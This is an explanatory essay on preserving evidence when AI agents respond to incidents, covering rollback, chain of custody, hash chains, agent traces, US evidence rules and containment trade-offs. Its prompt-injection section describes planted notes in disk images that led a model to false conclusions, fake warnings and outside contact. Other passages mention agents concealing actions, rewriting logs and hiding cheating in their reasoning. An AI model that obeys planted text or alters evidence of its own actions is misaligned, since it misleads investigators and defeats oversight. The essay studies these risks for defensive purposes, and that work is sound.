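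Recoverable deletion also protects only the layer it was built for. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS after a command inside the database had deleted its tables. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole storage volume. The storage system handles a command that empties a database like any other change to the data.

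The two approaches work best together. Tools should make common deletions recoverable, and the agent should choose quarantine for what they do not cover, such as processes, memory and services run by other companies. Developers can train the agent to prefer quarantine, but they should not rely on that preference to protect the only copy of a production database. Time limits also need care, because 48 hours is enough to notice that a website has lost its data but far too short for most investigations.

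### Tests of undo and rollback

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command, and it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes, though the user could still reject them. In one of these, it saw that a script had deleted the source folder and decided this was normal for a deployment.

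These conditions were easy because the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code and a missing file stood out. On a busy server, the list of changes could run to thousands of entries. The extra safety did not slow routine work for the user. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

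Rolling a system back can also destroy evidence. If an agent restores a server to how it was at noon, it may erase any log entries, malware and scripts added since. Zhong and colleagues point out that rollback in ZFS, a widely used file system, discards all changes made after the restored snapshot, including evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions in its journal, so a user can examine the failed attempt after the agent has undone it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, also preserves audit records and records of outside effects when it restores a checkpoint.

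Waghmare and Sufi measured how rollback affects other people's work. They had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else in some tests, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. A merge tool removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so the undo would have passed a simple check.

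According to Waghmare and Sufi, an exact undo requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, so a backup cannot undo a leak. In their file tests, an edit went ahead only if the system could first save the earlier version. The same rule would suit cleanup, where the agent would delete nothing until it had confirmed that a copy exists.

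*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that rollback was nearly absent from the work it covered and that researchers rarely measured it. Some newer designs aim to make rollback unnecessary. The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, holds back irreversible effects until it has checked them. Others help the agent retry. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its surroundings to an earlier checkpoint, while letting the agent keep information from the failed attempt.

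That information helps the agent avoid repeating its mistake, but an investigator needs the damaged system itself. Before rolling anything back, an agent should snapshot the damaged state and save it with the agent trace somewhere the rollback will not affect.

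## Chain of custody when an agent collects the evidence

A saved snapshot is much weaker evidence if nobody can show that it is unchanged. Chain of custody is the record of who collected, held, moved or changed a piece of evidence, and when. In their guidelines, Brezinski and Killalea recommend recording the place and time of collection, who collected or examined the evidence, how they stored it, and the details of each handover. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) says investigators should record every step from making the first copy to finishing the analysis, so that they can show nobody tampered with the evidence.

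This advice assumes that a person collected the evidence and could explain it later under oath. When an agent collects it, the record has to identify the agent's session, the model version, and the person who gave the instruction. Agents often work through an employee's account, so the system's ordinary logs record the agent's actions as the employee's. Giving the agent its own account avoids this.

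Responders can search a network for malware without a custody record. They need one when somebody has a reason to dispute the evidence, such as in a prosecution, an insurance claim, or an argument between a company and its AI supplier about who caused the damage.

### Collecting, storing and handing over

An agent collecting a disk, a memory image or a log file should do the following:

1. **Copy it.** The agent leaves the original alone where it can, and records where the original was, why it collected it and the exact command it used.
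2. **Hash the copy.** For a disk that nobody is using, it also hashes the original and checks that the two match. This doesn't work for live memory, which changes while the agent is copying it, so there the hash only protects the copy from then on.
3. **Record the time.** It uses a clock outside the compromised machine, because an intruder may have changed the machine's own.
4. **Record the tool and model versions.** If somebody later finds a bug in the copying tool, investigators can then work out which evidence it affected.
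5. **Store the copy where the agent cannot write.** In practice, a separate service accepts the file from the agent and then refuses any request from the agent to change or delete it.
6. **Hand it over to a named person.** That person recomputes the hash, confirms that it matches and accepts responsibility for the evidence. A shared team mailbox can't answer questions about what happened to a file.

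For the fourth step, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends giving the exact versions of the model and the system built around it, along with settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output. Investigators need these details to run the agent again under the same conditions.

Organisations will be most tempted to skip the handover, because everything else can happen overnight without waking anyone. A delay does little harm if the record shows it accurately. If the agent stored a disk image at 02:10 and an engineer accepted it at 08:30, the investigator only has to establish who could have changed the image in between. With suitable storage, only the few people who administer it could have done so.

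A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since the agent hashed it, but not that the data was genuine to begin with. If an intruder edited a log before the agent copied it, the hash will still match. Investigators have to detect the edit by comparing the log with other sources.

### A hash chain with three entries

The custody record itself is a file that somebody could edit. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. Each entry in the log gets a hash that covers both the text of the entry and the hash of the entry before it:

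*h*(n) = H( *entry*(n) ‖ *h*(n − 1) )

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has nothing before it, so it uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose an agent's log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. A real one usually has 64.

| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash if "212" becomes "2" |
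|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02, agent copies the server's disk | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. 14:09, agent deletes 212 customer files | b07c | 51e8 |
| 3. 14:15, agent reports the task complete | 88d1 | 2c46 |

Somebody later changes the second entry to record the deletion of 2 files. If they leave the old hash in place, anyone who recomputes it gets 51e8 instead of b07c. If they replace the old hash with 51e8, the second entry passes the check, but the third fails because its hash, 88d1, was computed from b07c. To hide the edit, they also have to recompute the hash of every later entry.

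Someone who controls the whole log can do that. The rebuilt chain ends in 2c46 and passes every check, since nothing in it shows that it used to end in 88d1. Recomputing even millions of entries takes very little time, so a longer log is no safer. If an agent can rewrite the hash chain, the chain can't show whether that agent altered the log.

The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody else. If the log's owner sent 88d1 to an outside party at 14:16, anyone can compare it with the end of the chain and see that the two differ. Making an altered log end in 88d1 is practically impossible with a good hash function. Entries written after the last outside copy remain unprotected, so an agent system that sends out its latest hash once an hour leaves up to an hour of entries open to rewriting. A destructive mistake takes much less time than that. Sending the hash before and after every deletion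 would be better.

Digital signatures help only if the agent doesn't hold the signing key, because otherwise it could sign the rebuilt chain too. Even when the key is safe, cutting entries off the end of a log leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the outside party also needs to know how many entries there were. The hashes will also still match if an entry was false when the agent first wrote it, as "2 customer files" would be.

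### What an agent trace can prove

Investigators often want to know both what an agent did and why. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into problems with the system (such as its training or the software around the model), problems with the context (such as a malicious web page), and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They say investigators need three kinds of information to tell these apart: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used.

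Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private data. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. These failures need different fixes, and Ezell and colleagues say that telling them apart would require the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace.

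The parts of a trace differ in how much they can prove:

| Record | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log from a separate gateway | Which command the agent sent, when, and what came back | What else the command changed |
| Log on the system the agent acted on | What happened there | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
| The model's full input | What information the agent had | Which part of it led to the action |
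| Visible reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | The real cause of the action |
| The agent's later explanation | Where to look next | What happened, or why |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence when the agent cannot edit them. An agent's account of its motives is much weaker. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They also cite OpenAI research which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating.

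Visible reasoning may also be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An innocent-looking trace therefore does little to clear an agent, though an incriminating one is more useful. If an agent wrote that it would delete a log to avoid detection and then deleted the log, an investigator would need a good reason to treat the two as unrelated.

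Even a complete log can leave out information that matters. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that keeps snapshots of each page, which may not show whether the user or the agent had agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session. They recommend saving a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. For an agent that manages servers, the equivalent would be a list of what existed before and after each command.

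The developer or the company running the agent usually has the most complete traces, and it may not want to publish its own mistakes. Ezell and colleagues write that developers "have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally" and that investigators should be able to request the full logs.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, an investigator may have no outside copy to request. Murtuza examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models locally, and recovered prompt histories stored as plain text. An investigator can easily read these files, but an agent with ordinary access to the user's files could probably edit them just as easily. The programs also store their data in different places, and llama.cpp has no standard location, so an investigator may overlook some of it.

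Investigators can have all the records and still not know what caused an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", and investigators have few well-tested methods for determining a cause from a trace.

### When the agent is a suspect

Suppose a coding agent deletes a production database while trying to fix something else. It has the commands it ran in its context, and it may have enough access to change the logs. If it also collects the evidence for the investigation, nobody can tell from that evidence whether anything is missing.

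Even an honest agent could leave out a log that it wrongly considers irrelevant, or write that "the database became unavailable" without mentioning its own command. METR's findings suggest that some agents may also conceal things deliberately, and the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included altered logs.

Independent records can also protect the agent and the company that built it. If the database disappeared because of a fault at the cloud provider, the provider will not trust a log that the agent could have rewritten.

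A serious objection to keeping a suspect agent away from the evidence is that it may be the only party able to act in time. Kubernetes might replace the affected container within minutes, erasing its memory, while the engineer on call is asleep. A rule that agents must never touch evidence of their own mistakes will sometimes leave the organisation with no evidence at all, which is much worse than having a memory image collected by a suspect.

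This objection is a good reason for the agent to start the collection, but not for it to control the result. The agent can trigger a prewritten collection script that runs under separate credentials and sends the evidence to storage that the agent cannot change. The system that runs the script logs when the agent triggered it. An investigator still has to consider what the agent did before triggering the script and what evidence the script does not cover, but no longer has to worry that the agent altered the collected files afterwards.

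Many organisations will have no such script. Without one, the agent should copy the most volatile evidence, note in the record that it may have caused the incident, and send the hashes to a person straight away. It should leave its own trace alone and, unless the harm is still going on, stop making changes. The investigator can give this evidence less weight, but it may be lost if the agent doesn't copy it.

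A second agent could take over the investigation if it has separate credentials. It should start with the raw logs, because if it runs the same model and reads the first agent's summary first, it may repeat the first agent's mistakes or accept its explanation too easily.

The best protection is a gateway that records every tool call before passing it on, because it works whether or not the agent notices that anything has gone wrong. But tool calls can contain passwords and customer data, so the gateway's log becomes another thing to secure. The gateway also misses anything the agent does by another route, such as through a program it has left running in the background.

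### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An agent that reads evidence is vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike a tool that only copies it. Attackers can write text in files, log entries or messages that looks like an instruction to the AI reading it. Digital forensics is unusually exposed to this because the suspect may have written most of the evidence.

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues tested the danger in October in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). They built disk images containing made-up evidence and planted an unconcealed text note in each. A small open model, Gemma 4 12B, then examined the images through Autopsy, a widely used forensic program. The connection to Autopsy was read-only, but the researchers gave the model an extra tool for two of the three demonstrations, as an examiner might.

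In the first demonstration, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that described them as pictures of a dinosaur. When asked whether there were any rhino pictures, the model answered no and cited the note. It could not check the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. In the second, the planted text led the model to write a false warning on the examiner's computer that the disk image was corrupted. In the third, the model contacted an outside address, which could have alerted a suspect that somebody was examining the device.

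The third result is the most worrying. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the note might be an attack, but the model still complied. A safeguard that relied on the model to notice the attack would therefore have failed.

These were single runs meant to show that the attacks are possible, so they don't show how often the attacks succeed. In wider testing, each attack also worked on some other small open models, but less often on the larger ones, and many attempts failed because the model never opened the note. Breitinger and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may well do better. But they also didn't hide their notes. A real attacker could use text that software extracts but a person viewing the document doesn't see, so an examiner who reviewed the files might not catch it.

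Limiting the agent's tools helps with some of this. Without network access, it cannot contact an outside address, and without a general tool for writing files, it cannot plant a false warning. Neither limit prevents it from reaching a wrong conclusion. To address that, the researchers gave the model the photographs themselves, and one of the two models they tried then flagged that the note contradicted them.

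Breitinger and colleagues also assumed that investigators had already hashed and stored the originals, so the model worked on a copy. A responder agent may not have that protection. It reads the intruder's files on a live system, often with permission to delete things, so text planted in those files could lead it to destroy evidence as well as misread it. This is another reason for the agent to copy evidence to secure storage before reading any of it.

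*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, November 2026) found that removing suspicious text before the model sees it can make matters worse. The study tested four models on four security tasks: rating the severity of an alert, summarising an incident, recommending a response, and extracting indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a malicious web address, that responders can search for elsewhere. Each model faced 64 poisoned cases per task. Some of the planted instructions were obvious, some looked like ordinary operational text, some were spread over several pieces of evidence, and some stayed in the agent's memory between steps.

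The models were weakest at rating alerts. With no defence, they gave the wrong rating in 27% to 56% of poisoned cases. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares count all of these as successful attacks, which overstates the damage because the models got some of the same cases wrong even without the poison. A fairer measure is how often a model rated the clean version correctly but the poisoned version incorrectly, which happened 19% to 25% of the time.

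Removing the suspicious text, with no other defence, raised the error rate for all four models to between 41% and 73%, apparently because the filter took out context the models needed to judge how serious the alert was. When the researchers applied a broader filter, designed for summaries, to indicator extraction, the models found only 51% to 75% of the indicators, because the strings that look most suspicious are often the ones responders are searching for.

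StateFence, the researchers' own system, uses a different defence for each task. For summaries, it strips out text that looks like an instruction. For indicators, it keeps a separate list of candidates and records where each came from. For alert ratings, it applies fixed rules that can overrule the model, for example by forcing the highest rating when someone appears to have abused an administrator's account. With StateFence, the share of cases that poisoning turned from right to wrong fell to between 2% and 6%, and the models found 94% to 98% of the indicators. In a test that linked several tasks, StateFence raised the success rate from 58% to 89%, while the broad filter lowered it to 47%.

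These results probably overstate how well StateFence works, because people wrote its rules by hand with this kind of case in mind, and an attacker who knew the rules could try to work around them. The tests included attacks written with the rules in mind, but only on 12 cases. The models are also at least about a year old. The finding about filters is more likely to last, since it depends more on what investigators need from the evidence than on the model.

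An agent should therefore never filter the stored original. If the model needs a cleaned version, the agent should save it as a separate file and record its hash, which original it came from and what the filter removed. The planted instruction is itself evidence, because it may show what the attacker wanted to hide and that they expected an AI to investigate.

### Authentication in US courts

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that offers a record to present enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. This is a low bar. For a machine-made record, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party meet this requirement by describing the process that made the record and showing that the process produces an accurate result.

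Often nobody has to testify about this. Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate instead for a record that an electronic process generated, and Rule 902(14) allows one for data copied from a device, typically on the basis that the hashes of the copy and the original match. An agent can compute the hashes, but a qualified person who understands how it collected the evidence has to sign the certificate. The named person who accepts the handover should therefore know how the agent collected the evidence, as well as where the file is.

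A log can be authentic, meaning it is exactly what an agent's software produced, and still misstate what the agent did. Critics of Rule 901(b)(9) say that it confuses authenticity with accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay examining federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, describes a suggestion to abolish the rule. A memo to the rules committee warned that abolishing it could have unintended consequences for simple machine-made evidence.

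The proposed Rule 707 is about reliability. It would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule would probably cover an agent's conclusion that the intruder got in through a stolen key, but not the agent's log of the commands it ran, since the log gives no opinion.

Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. At its 7 May 2026 meeting, it decided not to advance the rule, as its chair explained in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. It drafted a revised version, which would need a new round of public comment, and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.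 The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised draft is still a useful guide to the questions a judge might ask. It would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. The accompanying note suggests that courts consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. Because an agent's steps vary from run to run, auditing the saved trace would usually matter more than trying to reproduce the result. If an expert witness relies on the agent's analysis, Rule 702 already requires that reliance to be sound.

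Furman also reports that the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer can ask an engineer why they deleted a file and test the answer, but asking the agent would only produce more output whose reliability somebody would have to show.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). But the draft covers text as well as images and sound, and a convincing server log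 is much easier to fake than a video. A company whose agent sent the log's hash to an outside party on the day of the incident could at least show that the log was not fabricated later.

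## Weighing evidence against fast containment

Collecting evidence properly takes time, and an incident can do more harm in the meantime. The agent can usually isolate a machine to stop the harm and collect the evidence afterwards. Preserving evidence normally conflicts with eradication rather than containment, and eradication can often wait once the agent has isolated the machine.

Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a page of course notes, recommends "capture before you contain" but also recommends isolating quickly in most incidents. An agent can follow both recommendations, though they seem to conflict, by saving the list of open connections, isolating the machine, and then copying its memory.

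Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the first edition of its book on reliability engineering, gives engineers a similar rule for major outages. It tells them to resist the urge to look for the cause straight away because "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority", though they can still save logs and other evidence as they go. Its suggested emergency measures include diverting traffic away from a broken group of machines and switching off subsystems to lighten the load. Neither measure wipes anything, so engineers can still examine the broken machines afterwards.

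Another chapter, Google's *Managing Incidents*, has a shorter version: "Stop the bleeding, restore service, and preserve the evidence for root-causing." An agent that misread this as a sequence would rebuild the server before saving anything from it. The agent should restore service on other machines and leave the broken one alone if it can, and otherwise save the evidence before it rebuilds.

Google wrote these chapters mainly with faults in mind. Unlike a fault, an intruder may react to the cleanup, so the agent needs some idea of how much time it has.

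### How fast attackers move and how long copying takes

Security companies often measure an attacker's speed by "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* covers a report in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier.

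Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is mostly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so it doesn't mean that encryption starts 22 seconds later. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

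These times are all measured from the break-in, but the agent can't respond until it notices the intruder. In Mandiant's cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. Sophos (2026), which analysed 661 of its own cases, found a median of three days. An intruder who has been quiet for two weeks will probably do little in the next five minutes, although the agent can't count on it. Speed matters most when the alert comes within minutes of the break-in, or when the intruder has already started to copy or encrypt data.

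Ransomware can encrypt files very quickly. In 2022, Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds and 42 Minutes* tested 100 ransomware samples from ten families on 98,561 files totalling 53 GB. The fastest family, LockBit, encrypted them in a median of 5 minutes 50 seconds, or about 17,000 files a minute. The average of the ten families' medians was just under 43 minutes.

Those timings are old and may overstate how long encryption takes now. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) describes newer families, such as BlackCat, that encrypt only selected parts of each file. Kraken ransomware measures how quickly the victim's machine can encrypt a test file, then uses full or partial encryption depending on the result, according to TechRadar's *This is one benchmark you won't want to top*. It also deletes backups before it starts encrypting, which makes every file it reaches harder to recover.

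Copying memory is slow by comparison. *A scenario-based quality assessment of memory acquisition tools and its investigative implications* (Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools on a Windows virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. Average times ranged from a little over two minutes to more than 12, depending on the tool and what the machine was doing. At its median pace, LockBit would encrypt about 38,000 files during even the quickest of these copies. If copying time grows in proportion to memory, a server with 256 GB would take more than an hour.

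Slow copies also tend to be worse, because the memory changes while the tool is reading it. When the researchers looked for a program they knew was running, the standard method found it in at least 94 of 100 copies from each of the three faster tools, but in only 69 from the slowest. The slowest tool was much better at preserving signs of an open picture, and the researchers could not explain why. An organisation should still normally give its agent a fast tool, and test it before an incident.

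The time needed to preserve a disk varies even more. Copying one terabyte at 500 MB a second takes about 33 minutes, whereas requesting a snapshot from a cloud provider takes seconds.

### A rule for comparing the costs

When the agent can't both stop the harm immediately and save the evidence, it can compare the expected cost of waiting with the expected value of what it would lose. It should capture the evidence first when:

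*h* × *t* < *p* × (1 − *q*) × *E*

- *h* is the harm per minute while the agent captures the evidence
- *t* is the number of minutes the capture takes
- *p* is the chance that the evidence will matter
- *q* is the share of its value that survives elsewhere, such as in logs on another machine
- *E* is what the evidence is worth if it does matter

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the evidence will matter, it would be worth $100,000 if it did, and half of that value survives elsewhere. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000, so the agent can justify a delay that costs up to $10,000. All dollar figures here are illustrative.

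| Situation | Harm per minute | Longest justified delay | What the agent could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated server is offline | $200 | 50 minutes | Memory, and often the disk |
| An intruder is slowly copying data | $2,000 | 5 minutes | Memory, if the machine is small and the tool is fast |
| Ransomware is encrypting shared files | $50,000 | 12 seconds | A list of connections, a request for a disk snapshot |

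The first row shows that isolation is very useful because it reduces *h*, which gives the agent much more time to collect evidence, even though it doesn't make the evidence more valuable.

The agent should apply the rule to each item of evidence separately, because treating the evidence as one package would force it to save everything or nothing. During active encryption, $10,000 is far too little to justify a memory copy, but a two-second snapshot request costs about $1,700 and could easily be worth it.

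Some harm comes all at once, and *h* should include the chance of it. If the intruder has a 1% chance each minute of reaching a database whose loss would cost $1 million, that adds $10,000 a minute to *h*. The $10,000 of evidence then justifies less than one minute of delay.

Capturing evidence can also do harm. *I Guess it is Correct* (Rzepka, Mader and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 people who do memory forensics, and many cited the risk of crashing the machine as a reason not to copy its memory. One said this risk was often unacceptable for physical machines in production. However, the researchers knew of no study that had demonstrated the problem, and recent tests had revealed no instability. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of a crash that would cost $50,000, it should add $500 to the cost of capture.

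### When isolation does not stop the harm

Disconnecting a machine from the network does not stop ransomware from encrypting files on the local disk, so the agent has to stop the ransomware program. If the machine is virtual, the agent should usually pause it from outside, which stops the encryption and leaves the memory intact.

That memory could be worth much more than ordinary evidence because it may contain the key that decrypts the files. In the 2025 memory tests, the researchers recovered the key to an open encrypted volume from 399 of 400 memory copies. The tests used VeraCrypt, an ordinary encryption program that has to keep its key available while the volume is open, so ransomware keys will often be harder to recover. One practitioner in the 2026 survey said copying memory during encryption was "virtually impossible" because the ransomware takes up almost all the computing time and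 may destroy itself and its keys within minutes. The practitioner said a paused virtual machine would be ideal but called this wishful thinking. Pausing is more realistic for an agent that can do it seconds after an alert.

On a physical machine, the agent can try to freeze the process. If it can't identify the right process, or the freeze doesn't work, it should stop the encryption any way it can, including by cutting the power. This may lose the key, but the agent might not find the key anyway, and it can be fairly sure of losing more files if it waits.

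The agent should not use the formula to weigh danger to people, because that would mean putting a price on an injury. Google compares a major outage to an in-flight emergency, in which the pilot's first responsibility is to fly the plane and troubleshooting comes second. If a hospital's medication system starts showing the wrong doses, staff need to stop using it immediately, even if switching to the backup system destroys evidence of the fault. The hospital also urgently needs to know which patients received a wrong dose, so the agent should save that list as soon as it can without delaying the switch.

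Isolating a compromised system can endanger people. A compromised server might also carry alarms from bedside monitors, and an agent that disconnected it because it considers isolation reversible could leave a nurse unaware that a patient had stopped breathing. Operators should decide in advance which systems an agent may isolate.

Isolating a machine sometimes fails because the intruder controls a layer beneath it. Ransomware groups now often attack the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and Kutscher notes that encrypting its storage can disable all of them at once. Isolating one virtual machine does very little to stop this, and any snapshots on the same storage are also at risk. The agent needs to protect the storage and send its evidence elsewhere.

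Restarting a compromised device may not remove the intruder. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network devices, routinely survives reboots and standard cleanup. These devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators have few traces outside memory. An agent that rebooted one could erase the best evidence from its memory and still leave the intruder with access, so copying the memory first is worth a lot of downtime.

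### How well the rule holds up

Nobody knows *E* during an incident, because a strange program on one server might be a nuisance or the first sign of a break-in across the whole company. But the rule often gives the same answer over a wide range of values. If the evidence is worth ten times as much as the agent thought, the justified delay during active encryption rises from 12 seconds to two minutes, which is still slightly too short for the fastest memory copy in the 2025 tests. If it is worth a tenth as much, the agent can still spend five minutes on the isolated server, enough for a fast copy of a small machine's memory. The estimate matters mostly in cases between these two, so rough values that the organisation sets in advance for each type of machine would usually be enough.

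The agent can and should check *q* rather than assume that logs exist. Sophos found that cases of logs missing because of short retention doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. BRICKSTORM intruders have stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days would have no record of how they got in. If the agent assumes that half of the evidence's value survives elsewhere when none does, it will allow only half as much delay as it should.

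The answer also depends on whose interests *E* includes, since outsiders may need the evidence too, as in the OALABS case. Suppose $20,000 of the $100,000 is for the server's owner and $80,000 is for other companies that the intruder attacked from the server. An agent that counts only the owner's share will allow $2,000 of delay, or 10 minutes on the isolated server instead of 50.

The agent works for the owner, who has not agreed to pay for a stranger's investigation. It still seems reasonable for the agent to save evidence by default when doing so takes little effort, and to ask the owner before doing much more for somebody else's benefit. Delay can also harm outsiders. If the server is still attacking them, the agent should include that harm in *h* and isolate the server before trying to make a full memory copy.

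The rule also assumes the agent decides only once. In practice, the agent can often wait and learn more before deciding, but only if it hasn't already destroyed the evidence. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If someone may later learn how valuable a wilderness is, leaving it undeveloped has extra value, because they can still develop it later but can't undo the development. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain and might learn something by waiting.

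Suppose keeping a server offline for a full investigation would cost $15,000. Based on the earlier figures, the evidence it would preserve has an expected value of $10,000, so an agent that had to decide now should wipe the server. But suppose the agent could find out within ten minutes whether the intruder took customer data, which would settle whether the evidence matters. There is a 20% chance that it does, in which case the investigation has a net value of $50,000 − $15,000 = $35,000. Otherwise the agent wipes the server. Learning this first is therefore worth 0.2 × $35,000 = $7,000, while waiting ten minutes costs only $2,000.

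This argument doesn't always favour preserving evidence, because the harm can be irreversible too. Nobody can recall leaked medical records, and a company without backups may never recover encrypted files. Waiting also has no value if the agent won't learn anything. *Information and the concept of option value* found that the option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole, and that some standard conclusions change when the choice is not all or nothing. An agent rarely faces an all-or-nothing choice. It can save the memory, take a snapshot of the disk and then wipe the server, which loses much less evidence than wiping it straight away.

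### The case for wiping immediately

There can be good reasons to wipe first. *Dear researchers* (2026) explains that fixing an outage differs from debugging because the aim is to get the system healthy as quickly as possible. Engineers therefore undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would want for a permanent fix. Mandiant likewise advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and fix the problem before a second group of attackers starts working inside the network. If an agent stops to investigate every alert, a problem it could have fixed in five minutes could become a disaster.

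Replacing a machine is also more reliable than trying to repair it, since "a cleaned-up system is not the same as a clean system" (Portland State's notes). And much of the evidence would never help anyone. One practitioner in the memory survey said that analysing memory is tedious and doesn't often reveal anything that other methods miss.

The main objection to fast containment is CISA's whack-a-mole problem, in which an agent that doesn't know how the intruder got in, or which other machines are affected, may leave the intruder a way back. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to identity-related attacks, such as the use of stolen passwords. Wiping a laptop doesn't cancel a password stolen from it, and if the agent erased the evidence of which accounts the intruder used, it may not know which passwords to change.

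Wiping a machine can also make it harder to choose a clean backup, because responders need to know when the break-in happened and the machine may have held the only record of it. If the intruder arrived 14 days ago, last week's backup may contain the same backdoor. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage and North Korean IT worker cases was 122 days.

These replies are much weaker for a disposable web server that stores no data, sends its logs elsewhere and can be replaced from a trusted image. If the agent has confirmed that the logs arrived, saved a copy of the malware and replaced any exposed keys, it can reasonably destroy the server within minutes. For most other machines, isolation provides most of the safety of an immediate wipe, and the agent can still wipe the machine later that day.

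### When to ask a person

An agent that asks before every step will be too slow against an intruder who needs only minutes. For ordinary machines, the organisation should let it save logs, take snapshots and isolate the machine without asking. It should ask a person when:

- it is about to destroy what may be the only copy of important evidence
- isolating a machine would interrupt an essential service or could endanger somebody
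- the rule's answer depends on a guess about what the evidence is worth
- saving the evidence would cost the owner a lot and mostly benefit other people

The agent should also ask before acting when people are already working on the incident. Google describes an imaginary outage in which an engineer makes a well-meant change without telling the person in charge, and the remaining servers restart and fail. Google recommends letting only the operations team change the system during an incident, under an incident commander who coordinates the response. A responder agent should either be part of that team or make no changes.

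A good question is short and says what the agent will do if nobody answers. The agent might write: "I isolated the payroll server at 02:14. Rebuilding it would erase its memory, which I am now copying. May I rebuild when the copy is complete? If I hear nothing, I will leave it isolated." The person can answer this in a few seconds, and the agent can keep copying while it waits.

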